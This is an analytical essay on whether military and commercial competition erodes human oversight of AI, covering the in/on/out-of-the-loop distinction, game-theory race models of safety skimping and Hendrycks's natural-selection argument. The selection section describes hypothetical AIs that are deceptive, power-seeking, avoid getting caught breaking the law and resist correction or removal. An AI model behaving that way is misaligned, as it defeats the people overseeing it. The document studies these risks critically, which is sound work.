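# Military speed pressure as a model of how competition erodes human oversight of AI

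## The military argument and its general form

Military speed pressure is the incentive for armed forces to hand decisions to machines because an opponent's machines may act before people can. American and Chinese strategists took up the idea in the mid-2010s, as machine learning improved, and some concluded that war would push people out of many decisions even if no army wanted that. Writers on artificial intelligence similarly claim that companies and governments competing over AI will cut back human oversight, meaning people's ability to check, stop or correct what an AI system does, or how its makers build and release it.

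Both are versions of a competitive-necessity argument, the claim that rivals' speed will force an actor to drop human oversight. The argument does not depend on anyone being reckless or liking weapons that pick their own targets. The military version is more concrete because it involves real weapons, distances and reaction times, so it is useful for working out what must be true for the argument to hold.

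### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy classify systems by where a person stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle from detecting something to acting on it.

When a human is in the loop, a person approves each action. Most drones at the front in Ukraine worked this way when Paul Scharre spoke on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said there were tens of thousands of them, mostly under remote control. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

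With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, the crew of a US Navy warship switches its air and missile defence system to automatic mode when missiles may be coming. The system then detects the threats and shoots them down, and the crew can switch it off.

When humans are out of the loop, they can neither approve an action nor stop it in time. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, gave the example of a fire-and-forget weapon that surveys the battlefield after launch, picks out one tank as the likely command tank, and attacks it (quoted in Hot Air's *How would autonomous weapons systems work?*, 2018).

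Whether a crew is "on" or "out of" the loop depends more on its time budget than on the system's design. The time budget is the time between noticing an event and the last moment at which a response still works. A ship's crew with two minutes can exercise real oversight with an off switch, but a crew with four seconds is out of the loop for that shot, even though the switch is still there. A faster attack is therefore enough to make a navy lose control of single decisions, even if the navy hasn't changed its policy or removed any switch.

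### The argument as its authors put it

At the Atlantic Council on 2 May 2016, Work asked how the United States would respond if its rivals "go to Terminators" while American machines were still only helping people, and if the Terminators could decide faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre (2021) quotes the question in full and builds on it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*.

The phrase "even if they're bad" is important because it means Work was asking about replacing people with machines when this makes individual decisions worse but still brings an overall advantage. If machines decided both faster and better, replacing people would be an ordinary improvement.

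Work's own programme, the Third Offset Strategy, aimed to preserve an American military lead by pairing people with machines, not by building Terminators. DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reports that, at the same event, he described it as using a computer to help a human make better decisions. The previous December, Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, had told a CNAS audience that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but he made an exception for attacks "at machine speeds", when he wanted a machine that could protect American forces. He mentioned Israel's Iron Dome, which works out where incoming missiles will land and doesn't fire at those headed for empty ground, and cyber defence, where he thought no human operator could keep up.

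The official position therefore already contained a limited version of the argument, since it left decisions to people except in defence against attacks too fast for people to handle. It was still unclear how far that exception would spread, and Work's colleague Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, thought Work was too hopeful about this. In a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Kendall warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control while its adversaries let their robots decide when to fire.

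In the December speech, Work also guessed that authoritarian governments would be the first to adopt full automation, suggesting that they regard people as the weak link. He cited as a precedent the Soviet plan for a completely automated complex of sensors and strike weapons.

Some Chinese military writing seems to fit the guess. In 2016, Chen Hanghui of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) Army Command College wrote of a coming "singularity" on the battlefield, the point where combat moves too fast for people to follow, so they have to leave most decisions to "highly intelligent machines" (quoted in translation in Scharre's *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*). In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese-language sources, Kania (2017) thought the PLA might be less averse than the American military to taking humans out of the loop.

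But Kania credited the idea only to "certain PLA thinkers", found no formal PLA strategy for AI, and expected the PLA to worry too about controllability, meaning whether operators can predict, limit, stop and correct a system. She also noted that early PLA thinking drew on careful study of American military projects. The two literatures are therefore not independent evidence, because strategists on each side were drawing partly on the other's plans. CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (July 2024) quoted an analyst, Jacob Stokes, who saw no meaningful AI-enabled autonomy in any of the PLA's weapons. On that evidence, the rival in Work's question was still hypothetical eight years after he asked it, at least in China's case.

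The American counterpart to the battlefield singularity is "hyperwar". John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, set out the idea in a naval journal, and C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) brought it to a wider defence readership. An extract from their work in FORCE, an Indian defence magazine, defines hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Writing for NDU Press in 2021, Husain described it as a type of "conflict and competition", a broader category than war.

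One of the two men who promoted the term ran a company that sold AI, which is a reason to want other evidence for the forecast, though not to dismiss it. Scharre takes the same possibility seriously but thinks it unlikely in the near or even the middle term, except in cyberspace, where he expects people to cede control much sooner.

Scharre's main contribution is to explain why an army might automate even if its own officers oppose it. He told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers tend to say they want humans in the loop because they know AI systems sometimes make mistakes, though keeping humans in the loop is not official US policy. But he thinks armies will adopt what works on the battlefield whatever their officers prefer, as they adopted tanks even though cavalry officers were not keen on them. Once one army gains an advantage by automating, its opponents have to do the same or risk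 defeat.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* treats military speed pressure as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. If one state shortens its reaction time, its neighbour becomes more exposed and does the same. Their relative position ends up roughly where it began, but both sides have less human control, even though each step was reasonable for the state that took it. Scharre expects any such change to happen gradually over decades, so there may never be a moment when anyone decides to remove the human.

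### Five conditions

This is a necessity, and not just a temptation, only if five conditions all hold. Each condition rules out an alternative the army would otherwise have.

1. Faster action wins. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) expected success on the battlefield to depend more and more on making "algorithmically aided decisions faster". If speed buys little, a slower side loses little by keeping its people. Scharre's best case is something like a gunfight, where even a split-second lead in shooting first can substantially raise the odds of survival. Elsewhere physics sets the pace. He points out that missiles may take 20 minutes to arrive and that a ground invasion takes days at minimum, however quickly software chooses the targets.

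2. Human review is the slow step, and nobody can speed it up. An "aided" decision still has a person in it, so speed alone does not remove anyone. The US Army wants to cut the time from a satellite image to useful targeting data for its artillery. Scharre put that time at hours and thought it might fall to minutes with people still involved, because much of the saving comes from automating the message-passing around the decision.

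3. A side that falls behind cannot recover. This is plainly true of a ship that a missile has sunk. It is less clear for a whole army. In the First World War, as Scharre recounts, commanders kept throwing men at machine guns, Britain lost 19,000 on the first day of the Somme, and tactics caught up with the weapons only in early 1918. The British army adapted disastrously late and was still on the winning side.

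4. The errors that review would prevent cost less than the delay. Work's "even if they're bad" takes this for granted. In September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, had little time to judge the report. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. It had mistaken sunlight glinting off clouds for launches. An automatic response would have saved a few minutes at a cost nobody would accept.

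5. Nobody can enforce a common limit. Financial regulators, who have had to deal with episodes such as the 2010 Flash Crash, can impose automatic trading halts on every firm in a market. The summary of Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), also by Scharre, notes that battlefields have nothing of the kind. States can still make promises: the American and Chinese presidents, Biden and Xi, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scharre would like to see more states join, but he thinks such a promise hard to verify, because the evidence lies in software and procedures and inspectors cannot count those as they count silos.

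Close-in missile defence comes nearest to meeting all five conditions. Time is short, the person is the slow part, a hit may be impossible to recover from, the usual target is a missile rather than a human being, and no outside authority can call a halt. Errors still do harm, and Patriot air defence batteries were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. The close fit probably helps explain why armed forces accepted automation in this area first, and they have had such systems since at least the 1980s. But the fit is specific to missile defence, so anyone extending the argument to the rest of war, or beyond war, has to show that the conditions hold there too.

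### Operating speed and development speed

"Speed" means two things in these debates. Operating speed is how fast a deployed system must act, which determines whether a person can review individual decisions. Development speed is how fast new systems are built and released, which determines how much testing they get before use. The military argument is about operating speed, while most claims about AI races are about development speed.

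In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a 2016 talk in Brussels, Work asked his audience to picture 60 missiles coming in at once, more than any human could sort out. In a missile interception, the attacker and the missiles' flight time determine how long the defender has to respond, and the defender cannot extend that time.

Suppose a company has finished training an AI model, a rival plans to launch a competing product next week, and the company's own testers want three more weeks before release. Nobody has to react in seconds, so people can read the test results, argue about them and choose a date. The company may lose customers or investors by waiting, perhaps many, but it sets the deadline and can move it.

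The interception is good evidence that people cannot review 60 decisions in a few minutes, but it is no evidence about whether three weeks of testing would ruin a company. Likewise, a company's decision to skip tests doesn't show that people are too slow to check its model's work. The company had time to test, and once the model is released, much of its work may be slow enough for a person to check every answer. The claim that a side that falls behind cannot recover also looks weaker in the military case. In his December 2015 speech, Work expected "a lot of fast followers" in military AI and warned against counting on a lasting advantage, which suggests that a state can be late with a new system and catch up.

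Armed forces also face pressure to develop systems quickly, which Scharre distinguishes from the tempo of battle. His example is the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline and did not mention an enemy. Organisations evidently cut tests for internal reasons too, so a skipped test is weak evidence of pressure from a rival.

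The two kinds of speed can even conflict, because pressure to operate faster can be a reason to develop more slowly. If a crew has no time to review a shot, the checking has to happen earlier, in design and testing. Work drew this conclusion himself. According to Breaking Defense (2017), he defended the Pentagon's slow and much-mocked testing procedures as part of the answer to the dangers of military AI, because an armed force uses them to convince itself that its machines will reliably do what it expects.

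Public debate often treats speed in combat and speed in adopting AI as the same thing. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, saying that military AI will be a race "and therefore speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Hegseth was ordering the armed forces to bring AI into their systems sooner, although "speed wins" could also describe combat. In 2015, Robert Work similarly said that a bank's advice to businesses about adopting AI early applied directly to military competition.

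The contest to develop AI is also much larger outside the armed forces. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the US military was spending about 1 percent of its budget on AI, far too little for an arms race, while technology companies were spending enormous sums on the next generation of systems. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have modelled that kind of contest as a race in which teams skimp on safety, and Dan Hendrycks has reached a similar conclusion by arguing from natural selection.

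The general claim is that companies and states competing over AI are in the same position as the armies in Work's question. Those that keep people checking individual actions, or new systems before release, will lose ground to rivals that check less. Each will therefore either give up more oversight than it would like or lose its place to others that do.

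## Race models: why rivals spend less on safety

A race model is a game-theory model in which rivals gain speed by taking fewer safety precautions. Economists and political scientists have built several with AI in mind. These models are a useful check on the competitive-necessity argument because modelers must specify how many rivals there are, how much each minds losing to another, and who suffers when something goes wrong. The results depend on these assumptions, which verbal versions of the argument usually leave open.

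### One race, one prize

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume would be so powerful that each team badly wants to finish first. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI gets built. Whatever precautions the losers took, that AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

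A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team loses when another succeeds first. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution gains a team at most one point. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point rarely changes the winner, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, it always can.

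Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/μ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then it has only added ε to the chance of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

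Now suppose each team knows only its own capability, x. Stronger teams have higher scores, so a team wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing gain against loss as before gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is how fast safety rises with capability. The solution is the straight line s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they rarely win, and so rarely suffer the consequences of their carelessness. Averaging over the possible winners gives a risk of 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

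If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the top two teams, separated by a capability gap Δ, matter. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must drop its own safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore lets the leader win only if s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or full safety if the gap is larger than e. A leader with a narrow lead has to accept low safety to keep it. When μ is at least e, the average risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

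With μ = 1.5, these formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that more enmity raises the risk in this model, and so do more rivals, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

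The equilibrium safety levels also don't show how much a team would lose by choosing full safety. Adding three competitors to a two-team race turns a mild temptation to cut safety into something close to a necessity. When two teams know nothing and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.75. If one chooses full safety instead, its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 35%, but its expected payoff falls only from 0.375 to about 0.347. With five teams, the others choose 0.3, and a team that chooses full safety wins less than 1% of the time and its expected payoff falls by 86%.

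### What rivals know about each other

In the 2013 model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. With two teams and e = 1, a team in this position chooses a safety level of 0.75. A team that knows its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, which is 0.75 for the strongest possible team and less for all the others. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, since organisations knew their resources but had no idea how hard the problem was.

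It is less clear whether it is then better for teams to know about their rivals, and in the table the answer depends on the level of enmity. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) traced part of the 2013 result to the rule that the highest score always wins. They modeled two states racing for a dangerous military technology and added luck, so that a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. A number they call decisiveness, m, sets how much more likely.

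When m is very high and enmity is high, public knowledge can be more dangerous than secrecy, as in the 2013 model. Two states that find themselves level both slash their precautions, since the smallest advantage decides the race. As m falls and luck matters more, cutting corners gains less, and closely matched states quickly become careful again. Weak states that don't know how far behind they are change their behaviour much more slowly, so secrecy becomes more dangerous. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the switch comes at m = 6, and secrecy is safer only in races at least that decisive. At that value, a lead of half a point wins about 95% of the time, and a lead of a tenth of a point about 65%.

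The Cold War illustrates both effects. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a huge Soviet missile programme, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. But when the Soviet Union openly showed its capability by launching Sputnik, the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own delayed satellite programme.

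These cases fit the claim that a state's beliefs about a rival change how hard it competes. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because they mostly show states spending and building more, which a state can do without skipping tests.

How much risk the weaker side takes also depends on how far behind it is. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can wait and learn more about a technology before using it. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits, but a hostile laggard that is fairly close gambles on a version it does not yet understand. If that laggard catches up, the shared risk falls. An even race can therefore be safer than one with a close, hostile laggard, which is the reverse of the 2013 result for rivals who know each other's strength. Making a technology somewhat safer can also raise the total risk in the model,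 because states that had held back from its most powerful version now find it worth using.

### Racing and pacing

All the teams in the 2013 model choose once, at the same time, and never learn whether a rival would have held back if they had done so themselves. Real companies watch each other for years. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down for safety without a government forcing them.

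The model has two firms, each of which sets its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, stays level or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

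A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing does. If both firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace, but both face the hazard. If one firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the real, changing hazard does. They show that the two amounts divide the possibilities into three regions.

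- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does.
- Between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not, since a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle region, the competitive-necessity argument is half right. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its current profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up, so it races. Yet two level firms that both paced would earn 0.4 on the same scale. Each firm is right that slowing down alone doesn't pay, but would be wrong to conclude that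 neither can slow down. What they do depends on what each expects the other to do.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. The effect of a higher hazard is encouraging, but it requires firms to judge the danger correctly. If capabilities start far above the threshold, the leader may race forever even when its rival is willing to pace, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much.

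Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their work. Suppose a firm keeps new models internal for a time L before releasing them, and its rival sees them only on release. A firm that secretly races then gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. The rival can start racing too, but it cannot take the lead back. In the middle region, provided the hazard never climbs too high, pacing holds up to some maximum delay, beyond which a firm does better by cheating. Outside that region the length of the delay does not change the outcome, since pacing fails below the lower boundary and holds above the upper one.

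This result concerns different information from the 2013 one, so the two don't contradict each other. Armstrong and colleagues asked what happens when a team learns how strong its rivals are and can use that knowledge only to adjust a single decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to the slow pace and can punish it if it isn't. Emery-Xu and colleagues had already noted that information may play a different role where rivals can make agreements and react to each other.

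In practice it is difficult to provide one kind without the other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside AI companies could shorten the delay. But an evaluator who reports that a company is keeping to an agreed pace will probably also reveal how close the company is to its rivals, and that knowledge is harmful in a very decisive race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar split within a single race, where verification slows the development phase but adds instability near the finish. The case for openness therefore looks strongest early in a race, before anyone is close to winning.

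Openness also does nothing about firms' pessimism about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If each firm expects the other never to stop, neither ever receives news that would change its mind, and both race forever.

### What the pressure is made of

Competition involves several incentives that call for different remedies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separated these incentives for three AI companies going through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Gan asked how much a month's delay would have to reduce the accumulated hazard before a company would accept the delay.

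If one rule set the pace for all three labs, a month's delay would require only 0.25%, to make up for receiving the reward later. A lab acting alone demands about 8.3%. Of that, 0.25 percentage points again reflect the later reward, and another 0.50 arise because each lab counts only its own third of the hazard its speed creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest, since a month's head start improves a lab's chance of becoming the market leader. In Gan's calibration, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under the common rule.

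If the contest were removed but labs still ignored two thirds of the harm they caused, the chance would fall to 12%. If labs competed but counted all of the harm, it would be 33%. Neither incentive produces a race this fast by itself, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed.

These figures show how the parts of the model fit together, but they are weak evidence of the parts' real size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose the strength of the contest so that labs would put half of their computing power into capability research. The 7.5% is therefore the value that makes labs race as fast as he assumed. If the contest is half as decisive, the race takes 29 months and the risk is 49%.

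Gan also considered labs that publish every capability finding immediately. Each lab's work would then advance all of them together, so none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Labs would learn what their rivals know, not only how capable those rivals are. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and Gan notes that their releases also reach foreign competitors.

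*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total budget is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed and existential risk rises. Giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises the risk depends on the size of the market, because a richer firm may also spend more on safety.

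Economists disagree about whether more rivals always means more danger. An earlier paper by Polborn (2025), which opens with the American and German atomic bomb projects of 1942, found that the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors and that adding more makes the players less reckless. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. Gan found that risk rose with the number of labs in every case he calculated, though individual labs may slow down as the field grows if each brings its own fixed hazard. The jump in danger from two teams to five in the 2013 example is therefore a result of that model and doesn't hold for competition in general.

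The models also disagree about what happens when one firm slows down first. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm that can credibly commit to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab would keep anyway, and speed up if it is small. His main example is on the boundary between these cases, where a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals and a large one slows them only partly. A government or company that wants to lead by example would need to know which case it is in, and nobody has measured that.

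### The fit to war

In these models, firms and states choose how careful to be in developing a technology or when to put it into use, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pause whenever they like. None of them faces anything like a missile already in flight. The models are therefore about development speed and support only the claim that rivals will test less before release.

Applying the 2013 model to close-in missile defence adds nothing beyond what timing the engagement would show, because the incoming missile isn't a player deciding how careful to be. One could still stretch the model to cover this case by treating s as the time a crew spends checking a shot. μ would then be very low, since a few seconds of checking outweigh any difference in equipment, and when μ is close to zero the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

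The development of the atomic bomb fits a race model much better, since it involved rivalry with Germany, a single decisive prize and a risk of disaster for everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues judged this very unlikely, though some worry remained until the test in 1945. But rivalry explains only part of what happened. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

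The models also assume that taking precautions slows a team down. In the 2013 version, each unit of precaution takes one unit off a team's score, so teams take fewer precautions because of the scoring rule as much as because of rivalry. A commander may have good reasons to reject that rule, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target also fails to hit the right one, and some writers argue that reliable control helps a side win. Even when the rule holds, players may not make the equilibrium choice, so researchers have also tested a race game on people in the laboratory.

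Who bears the harm from a disaster matters most. In the 2013 model, a team takes precautions only because it would lose its own reward in a disaster. If all the harm fell on outsiders, every team would choose zero safety, however friendly it was with its rivals. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model likewise count only their own lost profits, and they would pace more readily if they cared about anyone else's losses.

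The opposite problem arises if a disaster would reach a firm whatever it does. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the 2026 budget model, told UChicago Harris that firms might race for AGI even when they expect to lose by achieving it, because a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this kind of situation a "suicide region" and concludes that even an existential threat need not restrain the racers. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough hazard does restrain them. The results probably differ because of how much one firm can do about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm sets the hazard and can lower it by slowing down, whereas a firm that expects someone else to cause the catastrophe gains no safety by leaving the race. Liability would restore the link between carelessness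 and loss, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment.

Ordinary errors in war distribute harm differently from the disasters in race models, which set back all sides equally. When an air defence battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, its own side suffers and the enemy benefits, so an army has a stronger selfish reason to prevent that mistake than any team in a race model has to prevent a disaster. It may have a weaker reason when the victims are foreign civilians. A false warning of nuclear attack is closest to the models, because both sides would suffer if one acted on it.

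Losing a war can also be worse than the models allow. Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at e = 1, where a rival's success is exactly as bad as a disaster, and Stafford and his co-authors assume that a shared disaster is always worse than losing. A government facing conquest might think losing is worse. Enmity between most companies is well below the e = 1 limit, since losing a market to a competitor is not a catastrophe for everyone, and in the 2013 example halving the enmity between two ignorant teams removes the risk. Anyone who claims that AI companies are under wartime pressure has to argue that they see a rival's success as close to defeat in war.

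## Natural-selection arguments: do competitors without human oversight take over?

In a race model, someone at each company or ministry decides to take fewer precautions because the rewards favour it. In a selection argument, a practice can spread without any such decision, because the organisations that use it survive or grow more than those that don't. Suppose ten companies use AI, five of them always have a person check its work, and none of the ten ever changes its policy. If the five that don't check grow faster, most of the industry's work will eventually go unchecked.

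Good intentions help less in a selection model than in a race model, where teams that trusted each other might hold back. A careful company can keep its promises and still shrink until they have little effect. But the selection argument requires conditions that race models can ignore. Organisations must differ in how much they check their AI systems, those differences must last long enough for selection to act, and the checking must be what slows organisations down.

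Writers have used natural selection to argue for two separate claims. The first is that organisations that check their AI less will outgrow those that check it more. The second is that selfish AI systems, meaning those that promote their own survival and spread at people's expense, will become more common than other systems. The first could happen without the second. For example, an army that left every firing decision to weapons that do exactly what their designers intended would have less oversight but no selfish AI.

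### From variation to selfishness

The best-known selection argument about AI comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and different kinds must spread at different rates (differential fitness). None of the conditions requires genes, so they can apply to ideas, web browsers or AI systems.

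Hendrycks expects variation because he thinks many useful AIs will develop side by side, rather than one system suddenly becoming all-powerful. Armies, corporations and individuals want different things and will adapt AI systems to their own goals. Varied groups tend to make better decisions than single experts, which could be a reason to keep people involved. But he thinks this will no longer apply if AIs become better than people at every mental task, much as adding toddlers to a jury of adults wouldn't improve its verdicts.

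The retention condition is easy to satisfy because developers build new systems from old ones. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before.

On differential fitness, Hendrycks defines an AI's fitness as how far it spreads. Useful systems spread because customers buy them and competitors imitate them. A system that only appears useful may also spread, as may one that its owner finds awkward to switch off because the whole business depends on it.

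The last step of the argument is that selection favours selfish traits. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, regardless of intent. He compares an AI agent under the rule "don't break the law" with one under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can and more, so it will sometimes get better results for its owner, and other companies will then copy it. Because software generations can be very short, he thinks the most influential AIs could soon be deceptive, power-seeking and hard to remove. He says this isn't certain and that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it.

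The step to selfishness is weaker than the three before it. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes in a population. Let z be how readily an AI accepts correction, w the number of successors it has, W the average of w, and d the difference between an AI's z and that of its successors. Then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × d)/W

The first term, a covariance, measures whether AIs that accept correction have more successors. The second covers changes between generations, for example because developers retrain a model. Lewontin's conditions imply that selection will change some trait, but they don't determine whether the covariance is positive or negative. If customers abandon systems that resist correction, it is positive, and selection makes AIs easier to correct. Someone who predicts selfish AIs therefore needs evidence about which traits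 help AIs spread.

Hendrycks takes his evidence from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. It could also learn other games, but its decisions were harder to explain. Large language models later had abilities that their makers had neither intended nor predicted.

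This history supports the claim that opaque systems spread when they perform better, which is a reason to expect selection for less oversight. It hardly supports the claim that competition selects for selfish AIs, since AlphaZero was no more selfish than Deep Blue in any sense that should worry people. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness partly obscures this difference. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, so even an obedient tool can count as selfish if it sells well.

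Hendrycks describes the loss of oversight mainly in a story he labels hypothetical. People check an AI's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years in which nothing needed correcting. Companies and countries that resist such changes lose to those that don't. The first part of the story isn't selection, because a monopoly's managers could also get used to a reliable machine and stop checking it. Selection operates only when the more careful organisations lose ground, and its importance depends on how quickly they do.

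### Armies and companies under one pressure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, group military and commercial competition together as an "AI race". They argue that competition could push nations and corporations to rush AI development and hand control to AI. Armies might face pressure to adopt autonomous weapons and automated cyberwarfare, and corporations would have "similar incentives" to automate labour and put profits before safety. Hendrycks and colleagues then describe both kinds of competition as parts of one evolutionary process.

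The military and commercial examples involve different competitive pressures. In the military example, new weapons shorten the warning before an attack, and officials who would rather keep people in charge give machines control of retaliation because they fear they would have no time to respond. The stakes are also extreme, and leaders might accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction if they thought the alternative was a 99 percent chance of losing a war. In the commercial example, a clothing company keeps its manual looms while others industrialise. It loses because its costs are higher, and it doesn't have to respond to anything within seconds.

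Automation could eventually put companies under the kind of time pressure that a warship's crew faces. Once many companies have automated, their AIs would deal mainly with other AIs, and business would become too fast for people to follow. Regulators could in principle slow the market down again, however.

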